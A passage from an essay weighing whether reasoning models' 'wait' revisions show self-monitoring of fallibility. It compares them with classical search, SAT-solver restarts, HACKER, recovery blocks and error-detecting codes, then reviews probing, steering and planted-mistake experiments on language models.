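The model did much better after the researchers trained it further by rewarding correct answers. It solved nearly 70% of the puzzles when given the most computation. The original depth-first traces had solved only 57%. The researchers report that the model found search strategies absent from the traces it had copied.

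The learned member of a matched pair can be changed by its results. It can start with the same retreats as the program and end with better ones, without anyone rewriting its code. This makes self-monitoring possible in a way that fixed code does not, because training could lead the model to use a signal of its own unreliability if that signal helped. But a better order for trying numbers would also raise the score, and it would involve only facts about the puzzle. The improvement from 57% to 70% doesn't show which change took place.

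### Reward for correct answers

A model trained by imitation learns to write BACK because BACK came next in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever tends to earn a reward. Butlin thinks this difference matters for agency, because feedback in imitation specifies the right output for each input, whereas reinforcement learning can favour an output because of what it leads to later. Butlin adds that a system trained to copy a reinforcement-learning agent perfectly would still not be an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to what its outputs led to.

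A retreat is a good example of an output that is useful only because of what follows it. If a model learned to revise because revising after its own mistakes led to more correct answers, it would fit Dretske's argument much better than a model that copied A*. For a while, researchers seemed to have found such a model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the rewards depended on the output's accuracy and format. During training, the responses grew longer and more accurate, and DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Logic-RL* (2025) quotes the phrase that made the claim famous: "Wait, wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

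Later work undermined the idea that reward had created this behaviour:

- **No sudden change:** *Logic-RL* trained a model on logic puzzles and tracked words such as "check" and "verify" over 1,800 steps of training. They became more common gradually. Some reflection and checking was already visible by step 10.
- **Revision before any reward:** *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero. It already wrote "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

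*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began to use it after training on written reasoning from other models. In OLMo-3, "wait" was almost absent after the first stage of training on text, but reached about 4 uses per 1,000 tokens after a second stage whose data included written reasoning.

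Reward can even remove the habit. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" by training it on 512 examples, then rewarded it for correct answers. Afterward, the word did not appear in a sample of about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41% to 78%. Counting one word can miss revisions that don't use it, but the result still makes it unsafe to assume that reward taught a model to revise because revising helped.

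Reward can change what an inherited word goes with, however. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error added. They recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Depth-first search failed a similar test, but OLMo-3's behaviour did change when there was an error:

| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
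|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The model wrote "wait" more often in both conditions after reinforcement learning, but the increase was much larger after errors. To separate the two effects, Kou and colleagues used a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the rate after errors, F is the rate after correct steps, and z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. If "wait" were equally common in both conditions, d′ would be zero. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better guide to errors as well as a more frequent one.

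This result is the closest match to Dretske's argument among the systems trained by reward. The model learned the word from its training text, and reward on its own attempts made its use of the word depend more strongly on errors. The word's origin in imitation doesn't discredit the result, since people also learn phrases such as "hang on" from others before using them to good purpose. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers inserted the errors, so the test doesn't show that the model responds equally well to its own mistakes. The errors were also visible in the text, so a model could detect them by checking the arithmetic without assessing its own reliability.

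### Reversals that nobody demonstrated

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* reports reversals in a model that was not programmed to backtrack and had no written search traces to copy. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so the researchers could read off the answer it would give after any pass. They tested it on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and followed it for 30 passes.

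In one question, the researchers told the model that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are classified as. "Fish" was the leading answer at first, but the correct answer, "echinoderm", later overtook it. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. The researchers ranked the wrong options by their similarity in meaning to the question. The abandoned answer was the most similar wrong option in 72% of reversals, the second most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%. The model switched to the correct answer in 52% of reversals and to another wrong answer in the rest.

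The paper compares 72% with a chance level of 25% because there were four options. But the three figures cover only the wrong options and add up to 100%, so a third would be a fairer baseline. The result is still well above that. However, the most similar wrong option was also typically the first to take the lead, and a model can abandon an answer only if that answer is leading. To show that the model selectively rejects superficial matches, one would also need to know how often it keeps them.

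The model also adjusted to the difficulty of the question, taking 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously irrelevant. When the researchers removed the correct option, the model remained uncertain through all 30 passes. This behaviour is useful, and the researchers describe it as an ability "to be wrong, notice, and recover".

The evidence that the model was wrong and recovered is stronger than the evidence that it noticed its mistake. Suppose that one process in the model quickly favours words related to the question, while another works out the answer more slowly. "Fish" would lead until the slower process raised "echinoderm" above it. The model would have reversed its answer without any internal state that registered the first answer as a mistake, so there would be no trigger, either learned or coded.

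## Checking whether the system monitors its own fallibility

The model that moved from "fish" to "echinoderm" may have corrected its answer without registering that the answer was wrong. A system that tracks how likely its own processing is to have gone wrong would be a better candidate for self-monitoring. This fallibility monitoring seems a more promising difference from classical search than flexibility or learning, because it concerns the system rather than the problem. However, several classical systems seem to have something like it, including some far simpler than a language model.

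### Dead ends and mistakes

A system can reach a dead end without making a mistake, so reaching one is not evidence that the system is fallible. The program that looks for a way to make 13 from 2, 3 and 7 can detect dead ends but not mistakes. If a fault in its multiplier makes 2 × 3 equal 5 and affects nothing else, the program abandons the only branch that should reach 13, tests 31 final numbers, retreats 40 times and reports that the puzzle has no solution. Each retreat is correct given the numbers the program has at that point, but the program never detects the fault.

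A different fault would cause no retreats. If the adder made 2 + 3 come out as 6, the program would add 7, get 13 and stop at the first final number it tested. Its solution would be 2 + 3 + 7, which is 12. The program would have made a mistake, but it would not go back because it had not met a dead end.

A reasoner who writes "2 × 3 = 5" and then "wait, that is 6" withdraws the result but keeps the plan of multiplying 2 by 3. This program can't do that. It treats the result as correct and gives up the plan instead.

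Correcting "2 × 3 = 5" doesn't show that a reasoner is monitoring their own thinking. The equation is a false statement about numbers, and they could recognise it as false in a printed book. They might correct it simply because they know that 2 × 3 is 6, without any sense that their own multiplication is unreliable. We need a way to tell whether a signal is about the system's own thinking or about the subject of that thinking.

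### When a signal is about one's own thinking

Shea's account of metacognition classifies a signal by its correctness condition, which is whatever has to be true for the signal to be right. A fuel gauge that points to "empty" is right if the tank is empty, so its correctness condition concerns the tank. For Shea, a signal is about the system's own cognition if its correctness condition concerns a mental representation's content or a cognitive process, such as the reliability of that process. The system can have such a signal without having concepts of belief or reliability.

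Shea applies this criterion to the feeling of reliability that he thinks accompanies reasoning. He compares two inferences about cards:

- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom, so it is not blue at the top.

Both are valid, but most people make the green-card inference more easily. Shea suggests that drawing an inference automatically produces a feeling that roughly tracks how reliable that pattern of inference is. If the feeling is weak, the thinker is less confident in the conclusion and more likely to stop and think or look for more information. The feeling is correct, roughly, if the inference is reliable, meaning that its conclusion is likely to be correct if its premises are.

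The feeling ranges from high reliability to low, and the same feeling can accompany many patterns of inference. Experience adjusts it when a pattern leads to contradictions, failed expectations or disagreement from other people. Shea's example is the step from "something is F" to "there is a set of exactly the things that are F". The step seems innocent to philosophy students until they learn that it generates contradictions and become wary of it.

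All this is a hypothesis. The experiments Shea relies on measured people's confidence in their perceptions, memories and conclusions, not in the individual steps of an argument. He suggests that a weak feeling of confidence may be linked to the sense of error people report after a slip in a calculation. If so, the reasoner who wrote "2 × 3 = 5" might have had that feeling.

Even then, the feeling would be only a rough guide. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. People's sense that an answer is right depends largely on how easily it came, so it is least helpful with trick questions like this one.

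### Reward prediction errors

Much simpler signals may also meet the criterion. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, makes this case for a signal used in learning from rewards. Computer scientists devised the method before neuroscientists found a matching signal in the brain. In its simplest form, the learner stores an expected reward V for each action. When it takes the action and receives a reward r, it calculates the prediction error

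δ = r − V

and replaces V with V + αδ, where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the learner expected 4 and received 6, then δ is 2. With α at 0.1, the expectation rises to 4.2.

Dopamine neurons in the brain seem to carry this signal. In one experiment, a monkey received a reward, such as juice, about a second after a cue, such as a light. Once the monkey was used to the sequence, the neurons responded to the cue and not to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their activity dropped when it was due. The neurons were therefore responding to the difference between the expected and actual reward, not to the reward itself.

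A prediction error of 2 is correct only if the stored expectation is 2 lower than the reward, so its correctness depends on the content of another representation. A blog post about Shea's paper, also called *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), explains this requirement with a price tag. A remark that the price is lower than last week is metarepresentation because it is about what the tag represents, while a remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is only about the tag as an object. Shea adds that the error signal also works as an instruction to raise or lower the expectation, so it is used for control as well as monitoring.

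In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) similarly argue that a prediction error represents the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it was meant to predict. Their account concerns predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input.

If these arguments are right, a learning program a few lines long has signals about its own representations, so metarepresentation in Shea's sense can't distinguish reasoning models from classical programs.

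But a prediction error doesn't measure fallibility. In an example from Pain and Mann, someone wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. The light produces a prediction error, even though the figure explained what the person could see in the dark very well. A system can make a large error after good processing, or none after a lucky guess. To estimate its own fallibility, it would also have to track how often its predictions fail.

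### A two-way test

Nobody can read a signal's correctness condition directly off a brain or a language model, so a judge needs a test. If a trigger tracks the reliability of the system's processing, it should respond to a change in that reliability and not to a mere change of problem. This suggests two comparisons:

1. Keep the problem the same and make the system less reliable, for example by damaging its multiplier.
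2. Keep the system equally reliable and change the problem, for example to one that has no solution.

A trigger that responds only to the damage tracks the process or the hardware that runs it, while one that responds only to the change of problem tracks the problem. Many triggers will respond to both, and then it matters which has the larger effect.

Damaging the puzzle program's multiplier raises its number of retreats from 9 to 40, but the program is responding to the numbers that the faulty multiplication produces, not to its own reliability. The damage comparison should therefore use moments when the program has the same numbers to work with. When those numbers are 5 and 7, it proceeds the same way whether correct addition or faulty multiplication produced them.

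Systems also tend to be less reliable on hard problems. People make more mistakes in long multiplications than in short ones, so someone whose doubts increase with the length of the calculation might be tracking either the length or their own chance of error. One way to separate these is to give the person the same calculations when they are rested and when they are tired.

A trigger could pass both comparisons without representing the system's own processing. Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition* illustrates the difficulty with an example from vision. When someone sees a red object moving, one brain state represents its colour, another represents its motion, and a third combines the two to represent a moving red object. But since the motion state helps to cause the combined state, the combined state is at least as closely correlated with the motion state as with moving red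 objects. A theory that relied only on correlation would therefore wrongly imply that the combined state represents another brain state. Similarly, the two-way test can show what affects a trigger, but this isn't always what the trigger represents.

Pain and Mann use a theory in which a signal's content depends on what its sender and receiver were selected to do, whether by evolution, learning or explicit design. If a response to a signal is useful mainly when the system's own processing has gone wrong, that is a reason to think the signal is about that processing.

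The system must also use the signal. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues give the example of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The more the neurons' firing rates vary, the less reliable the estimate of length is. The variation carries this information even if nothing in the brain uses it, but it becomes a metacognitive representation only when the brain uses it to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

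### Solvers that restart when a search goes badly

Clause-learning solvers often restart their search from the beginning. They erase their current assignments but keep the clauses they have learned, so they can make better early choices the next time. Choosing when to restart is difficult.

Some solvers follow a fixed schedule called the Luby series:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

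A solver multiplies each number in the Luby series by a chosen base. With a base of 2, it restarts after 2 conflicts, then after another 2, then after 4, and so on. The schedule divides effort evenly between short and long searches. In the first seven terms, the 1s add up to 4, the 2s add up to 4, and there is a single 4. Audemard, Katsirelos and Simon (2009), in *GLUCOSE 1.1*, remark that using this series means "we don't know when to restart". The schedule depends only on the number of conflicts, so a Luby solver restarts at the same points whether the search is promising or hopeless.

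The solver Glucose monitors the quality of the clauses it learns. Each free choice starts a new level, which also includes every assignment the choice forces. A clause's literal block distance, or LBD, is the number of different levels its variables come from. In the example from the earlier explanation of clause learning, the solver chose a, then x, then c, and learned the clause (not-a or not-c). Since a is on level 1 and c is on level 3, the clause has an LBD of 2. Clauses with a low LBD tend to contribute more to solving the problem.

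Biere and Fröhlich, in *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, set out the rule Glucose came to use. (CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning.) The solver restarts when

average LBD of the last 50 clauses > 1.25 × average LBD of all clauses so far

as long as it has had at least 50 conflicts since the last restart. Suppose the average for all clauses so far is 8, which puts the threshold at 10. If the last 50 clauses average 9.5, the solver carries on, but if they average 10.5, it restarts. Later versions of Glucose can block a restart when an unusually large number of variables have values, because the solver may then be close to a solution.

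Biere and Fröhlich compared restart rules in another solver, Lingeling, on 300 problems from a 2014 competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. They also tried a smoothed version of the Glucose rule, in which each new clause updates a running average:

new average = α × latest LBD + (1 − α) × old average

A larger α makes the average respond faster. The solver restarted when a fast average rose more than 15% above a slow one.

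| Restart rule | Problems solved out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Best fixed interval (every 256 conflicts) | 168 |
| Best Luby schedule | 168 |
| Glucose rule, with a fast running average compared with the overall average | 178 |
| Glucose rule, with a fast and a slow running average | 181 |

Choosing the best fixed interval for each type of problem with hindsight would have solved 180 problems. The solver's signal was therefore about as useful as knowing in advance which interval suited each type.

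A learned clause is a statement about the problem, but its LBD also depends on the solver's choices, so the same clause can have a different LBD after different choices. On a fixed problem, a run of unhelpful choices can raise the recent average and trigger a restart. A harder problem doesn't necessarily trigger one, because doubling every clause's LBD would double both averages and leave the comparison unchanged. The rule therefore responds when the search is going worse than usual for that problem, although this may also happen because the search has reached a harder part of the problem.

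Glucose tracks the quality of its own search and uses the result to control it, so there is a strong case that it monitors itself. Its signal is graded, and evidence that a solution is near can override it. Plain depth-first search keeps no estimate of how well its search is going, and someone might deny that it monitors itself for that reason. The same reason doesn't apply to Glucose.

Glucose estimates how productive its search is, but it doesn't track the chance that one of its steps is wrong. A clause with a high LBD is just as true as one with a low LBD. Suppose a hardware fault led the solver to learn a false clause with an LBD of 2, and this clause ruled out the only solution. Glucose would treat the clause as especially valuable. Because it also uses LBD to decide which clauses to delete, it would probably keep the false one.

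### A program that debugged its own plans

HACKER, a program from the early 1970s, could find faults in its own work. Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* describes it as a problem solver that improved with practice. Its task was to move toy blocks in a simulated world. It kept a library of procedures labelled by the types of problem they suited, and when none of them applied, it wrote a new one.

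The new procedures often have bugs. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the task is to put A on B and B on C. The simulated hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. HACKER might write a procedure that puts A on B first, but then the hand has to take A off before it can lift B. HACKER protects results that it still needs, so removing A triggers an alarm. HACKER then matches the failure to a known type of bug, in which preparing for one goal undoes another, and swaps the two steps. It also stores a warning to check later procedures for the same fault before running them.

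HACKER represents the fault in its plan, whereas PLANEX could skip a pointless detour in a robot's plan without representing the plan as faulty. HACKER's alarm registers only that A is no longer on B, but its diagnosis is correct only if one step in the plan undoes the result of another. This correctness condition concerns the content of something HACKER produced, so there is a good case for counting the diagnosis as metarepresentation by Shea's criterion.

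HACKER's response also depends on its own competence. It raises an alarm on a three-block problem before it has learned to avoid the bug, but not on the same problem afterward. The response depends on the problem too, because some arrangements of blocks give the bug no chance to occur. But HACKER has no estimate of how likely a new procedure is to fail. A stored warning either applies to the procedure or doesn't, and HACKER can't infer from a long series of failures that its planning is poor in general.

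### Recovery blocks

Other classical designs deal with mistakes in the computation itself. In the 1970s, Brian Randell and colleagues at the University of Newcastle developed the recovery block, which lets a program keep working despite faults in its own routines. It contains two or more routines for the same job and an acceptance test for the result. The program saves its state, runs the first routine and tests the result. If the result fails the test, the program restores the saved state and runs the next routine.

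A recovery block for multiplying 2 by 3 could look like this:

```
save the current state
product = multiply(2, 3)
if product ÷ 3 is not 2:
    restore the saved state
    product = 3 + 3
    if product ÷ 3 is not 2:
        report a failure
```

The faulty multiplier returns 5, which fails the test because 5 ÷ 3 is not 2. The program goes back and adds 3 to 3 to get 6, which passes. It then adds 7, reaches 13 and solves the puzzle.

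Much like the reasoner who wrote "wait, that is 6", the program produced a wrong result, rejected it and replaced it, while keeping the plan of multiplying 2 by 3. People and reasoning models are therefore not the only systems that withdraw their own mistakes.

The recovery block also does very well on the two-way test. Once an engineer repairs the multiplier, the block never goes back on the same puzzle, or even on a puzzle with no solution, however many dead ends the search meets. Trying a different routine also makes sense as a response to a fault, because there would be no reason to do so if the first routine had worked. The theory that Pain and Mann use allows explicit design to give a signal its content. If that is right, a failed acceptance test plausibly represents a failure of the system's own processing.

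One could object that the test concerns only numbers, since it just checks whether 5 ÷ 3 is 2. But the reasoner may also have noticed only that 2 × 3 isn't 5, so a judge should reach the same verdict on both.

A more convincing reason to give the recovery block less credit is that its programmer anticipated the fault. The test covers only one routine, so it wouldn't catch an adder that returned 6 for 2 + 3. The block also keeps no record of its failures, so it would try the faulty multiplier first every time. A programmer could fix that with a few lines of code that count the failures. If the multiplier had failed in 8 of its last 10 uses, the program could estimate the multiplier's chance of failing again at about 80% and start with addition instead.

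### Error-detecting codes

Computers also check whether data has changed while being stored or sent. The simplest method adds a parity bit, an extra binary digit that makes the number of 1s even. The number 6 is 110 in binary. It already has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0 and the computer sends 1100. If interference changes this to 1000, the number of 1s is odd, and the receiver can request the data again. If interference changes two digits, the number of 1s is still even and the error goes undetected.

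With the same data, a noisier line leads to more resend requests. Sending different data over an equally noisy line barely changes the number of requests. The parity check therefore passes both comparisons, but it tracks only the hardware. The faulty multiplier's answer, 5, is 101 in binary, which has two 1s, as the right product does. A parity check would accept the wrong product as readily as the right one, as long as it arrived intact.

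Related codes can check arithmetic. For example, a processor can check a multiplication by comparing remainders after division by 3. For 2 × 3, the remainders are 2 and 0, which multiply to 0, so the correct product must leave a remainder of 0. The processor would reject a wrong answer of 5, which leaves 2, but accept a wrong answer of 9, which leaves 0.

Some hardware keeps a graded record of its own failures. Many servers count the errors that their memory corrects, and some stop using a region of memory when its count gets too high. The count is close to an estimate of the system's own unreliability, learned from experience and used to control which memory the system relies on. One objection is that storing data isn't reasoning, so these servers are monitoring equipment that their reasoning depends on, not the reasoning itself. Someone who checks whether their glasses are dirty is likewise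 monitoring their equipment rather than their judgements.

### Proof checkers

Solvers can have bugs, and separate programs exist to catch the resulting mistakes. When a solver reports a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values into the original clauses. A report that no solution exists is much harder to check. Modern solvers therefore keep a log of the clauses they learn, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each one follows from those before it.

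The checker assumes that every option in the learned clause is false and works out what follows. For (not-a or not-c), it assumes that a and c are both true. The original clause (not-a or not-c or d) then forces d to be true, but that makes every option false in the other original clause, (not-a or not-c or not-d). Because this is a contradiction, the checker accepts the learned clause. If the solver had wrongly learned (not-a) from these two clauses, the checker would assume only that a is true. Nothing further would be forced and no contradiction would follow, so the checker would reject the clause.

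A proof checker responds to the solver's mistakes, not to the difficulty of the problem. But it usually runs after the solver has finished, and the solver doesn't use the result. If an engineer connected the two so that a rejected clause made the solver go back, the combined system, not the solver alone, would monitor its own mistakes. The same applies when a reasoning model relies on an added monitor.

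### Requiring a graded, general estimate

Shea's notion of a feeling of reliability suggests a stricter condition that would exclude all these systems. A system would need a graded estimate of how likely its own steps are to be wrong, and the estimate would have to cover many kinds of step.

| System | What it tracks | Is the signal graded? | How general is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luby restarts | The number of conflicts since the last restart | No | It applies to any problem written as clauses, but ignores how the search is going |
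| Glucose restarts | The process: how productive the search is | Yes | It applies to any problem written as clauses, but doesn't cover mistakes |
| HACKER | The process: faults in its own plans | No | It covers known types of bug |
| Recovery block | The process: whether a routine gave an acceptable result | No | It covers one routine |
| Parity check | The hardware: whether data has changed | No, unless the system also counts errors | It covers any data, but not reasoning |
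| Proof checker | Another program's process: whether its clauses follow | No | It covers every clause in the log |

Such an estimate is valuable for reasons besides excluding these programs. A graded signal lets a system require more doubt before it takes a more drastic step. A slight doubt may justify repeating a short calculation, but only a strong one should make the system throw away an hour's work. A general signal can also make a system cautious about mistakes its designers never anticipated, whereas an acceptance test catches only the errors its programmer thought to test for.

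But a fairly simple program could meet the condition too. A programmer could extend the recovery block that counts its failures to every operation in a program, keep a separate record for each operation, and use one rule to determine when a result needs checking by a different method. The program would then have a graded estimate of its own unreliability that it learned from experience and applied to every step. Shea and colleagues similarly think that the most basic form of metacognition is undemanding and that simple reinforcement learning might be enough to produce it. It seems better to accept that such a program monitors its own fallibility than to keep adding conditions until no program can meet them.

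The condition is also too strict as a minimum. Someone who reliably notices their own mistakes when adding numbers, but no other mistakes, is still monitoring their addition. Gradedness and generality are better measures of how much a system monitors itself than of whether it does so at all.

A reasoning model that writes "wait" after a false equation has therefore done no more than a recovery block can. A signal that rose with the model's own chance of error would be stronger evidence of self-monitoring, especially if it worked for several kinds of step and affected whether the model revised them. Experimenters could look for such a signal by comparing calculations of equal length that the model gets wrong at different rates. Inserting an error into the text, as Kou and colleagues did with OLMo-3, tests whether the model can detect a mistake in what it reads. Because the insertion doesn't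 change the model's reliability, it can't show whether the model can estimate its own chance of making a mistake.

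## What experiments show about triggers in reasoning models

A reasoning model that writes "wait" after a wrong step may have an internal signal of its own unreliability. It may instead have detected a false statement in its earlier text, or it may write "wait" so often that some uses follow mistakes by chance. The text would look the same in each case, so researchers have had to measure and alter the models' activations and plant mistakes in the models' reasoning.

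Finding that a model's internal states carry information about errors is fairly weak evidence of self-monitoring, because the model may not use that information. The evidence is stronger if changing an internal state also changes the model's revisions. Planting a mistake shows whether the model responds to errors, but not whether it would have caught one of its own.

### Information about whether an answer is right

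A reasoning model often reaches an answer, doubts it and reaches another before it finishes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the activations of six open models contain information about which of these intermediate answers are correct. They worked in four steps:

1. They divided each model's reasoning into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" or a similar expression.
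2. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer into a neighbouring one.
3. They recorded the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of each chunk.
4. They trained a probe to predict Gemini's mark from those activations.

Many of the probes needed only a weighted sum of the activations, so the information was easy to extract. The probes did better on mathematics than on logic puzzles. The probe for one 32-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5) on problems from an American mathematics competition. The probe for an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 on logic puzzles.

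The probes' scores were also fairly well calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 were right. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues used the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups by score and averages the gap in each group:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |aᵦ − cᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, aᵦ is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and cᵦ is their average score. The error was below 0.1 for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, and never exceeded 0.14.

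So the activations contain enough information for a graded estimate of whether an answer is right, which fallibility monitoring could use. The estimate may not be general, though. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on primary-school mathematics scored 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic. A probe trained on logic scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on mathematics, but its calibration error rose to between 0.17 and 0.31. Probes that read a single signal of reliability should transfer better than this, although a probe could miss such a signal by relying on features specific to its training problems.

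The probes could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, their accuracy peaked at 79% and was only 14% lower a tenth of the way through a chunk. These early predictions might draw on the model's own tracking of how its work is going but, like those from Nwadike and colleagues' probes, they might just reflect the difficulty of the problem. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would help to distinguish these explanations, in line with the two-way test for fallibility monitoring.

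Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when a model should stop. Once the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed a threshold, the model stopped and gave that answer. This shortened the output by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information.

There are good reasons to doubt the title's claim that the models "know" when they're right. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must not be solvable from cues in the input. They re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers with access only to the input did just as well. They did not test Zhang's probes, but the same worry applies, because activations also encode the text the model has read and written.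 The probes may be detecting signs of error that anyone could find in that text. Training a classifier on the text alone and comparing its performance with the probes' would test this.

The researchers also ended most chunks just before a paragraph containing "wait" or something similar, so the activations at that point may partly encode whether the model is about to revise or finish. If models tend to finish on right answers, a probe could succeed by detecting which of the two the model is about to do. That would be interesting because it would tie correctness to revision, but the probe's score can't show whether it is happening.

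The claim that the models fail to exploit the information also goes further than the result. The 24% saving shows that they don't stop as soon as they could, but they might still use the same information to decide when to revise. To test this, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the revisions changed. In ChainSearch, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, steering with similar signals did not consistently improve answers.

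Training on long reasoning seems to make the information easier to find. A probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model but lacks that training. However, the two models also wrote different solutions, which could account for some of the gap.

### States that come before "wait"

Two studies intervened on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made it by training an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B, on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Since the ordinary model is available, researchers can compare the two to see what the training added.

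Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, made this comparison with a crosscoder. A model's activations at any point are a long list of numbers, and most of the numbers mean little on their own. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the list from a few components called features:

activations ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most of the f values are zero at any moment. The crosscoder in this study had 32,768 features and was trained on both models at once, so each feature had one direction in the ordinary model and another in the reasoning model. Comparing the lengths of the two directions roughly indicates whether a feature belongs to one model or both.

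The researchers wanted to know which features make "wait" more likely. They defined a feature's contribution as

contribution = P(wait) − P(wait, with the feature set to zero)

and averaged it over 620 pieces of reasoning cut off just before the first "wait". Calculating it exactly would have meant running the model again for every feature, so they used an approximation. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

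The features that raised it were mostly active where the model was reconsidering something, especially on the words "wait" and "But". Those that lowered it were more varied, with some active when the model was finishing its reasoning and others when it was starting again.

Troitskii and colleagues tested whether the features affect reasoning by steering the model with each one on a single problem, which was to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. One feature made the model return to its original approach, and another made it write "I don't know" over and over. Adding a third made the model wrap up, while subtracting it made the model keep trying. But many of the features that raised the probability of "wait" just made the model repeat the word, so they may only promote it.

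The researchers also tested steering with four features on 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. Steering with the three features that normally lowered the probability of "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84%. Steering with the fourth, which normally raised that probability, cut accuracy to 61%.

These experiments show that states preceding "wait" can influence what the model does next, but they don't show that those states track mistakes. The researchers chose features for their effect on the probability of "wait", and a feature could raise that probability because a step was wrong, because the calculation had gone on for a long time, or because a paragraph had ended.

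Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked slightly further back. They used GPT-4o to mark the revisions in 300 samples of the model's reasoning. Then they calculated a steering vector,

v = average activations shortly before a revision − average activations overall

The vector worked best when "shortly before" meant 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Adding it to the reasoning model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often.

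Ward and colleagues also calculated the vector from the ordinary model's activations on the same text. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical directions, and unrelated ones are close to 0). They were about equally good at making the reasoning model revise, but neither made the ordinary model revise. The direction therefore existed before the training on long reasoning, and the training gave it a new effect.

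This resembles Dretske's account of learning, in which an existing internal state comes to cause a behaviour. To apply that account, we would also need to know what the state indicated, and nobody knows that here. The vector from the ordinary model does not directly promote the word "wait", so Ward and colleagues suggest that it captures a more abstract concept. That concept could be error, uncertainty, or the end of a line of thought.

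The direction also predicts revisions poorly. It is active through much of the text, often with no revision following, and some revisions occur when it is inactive. Ward and colleagues think it may be one of several rules of thumb that together trigger a revision. They studied only one reasoning model, so other models may work differently.

In a control experiment that deserves a follow-up, Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, and they noticed that its text remained coherent. Noise makes a system less reliable without changing the problem, so a system that tracked its own reliability should revise more when noise is added. But they mention the effect only as an informal observation. The noise may have caused mistakes that the model then read in its own text, or it may have made "wait" more likely for reasons unrelated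 to reliability.

### Recovering from planted mistakes

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, directly tested how models respond to mistakes. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then planted a mistake, for instance by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

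In one problem, a worker named Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, then pointed out that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2 and recalculated her pay.

The researchers also had every model continue from altered solutions that another model had started. The results on primary-school mathematics were:

| Model | Advertised as a reasoning model? | Correct with no planted mistake | Correct after a mistake planted in its own text | Correct after a mistake planted in another model's text |
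|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | No | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | No | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
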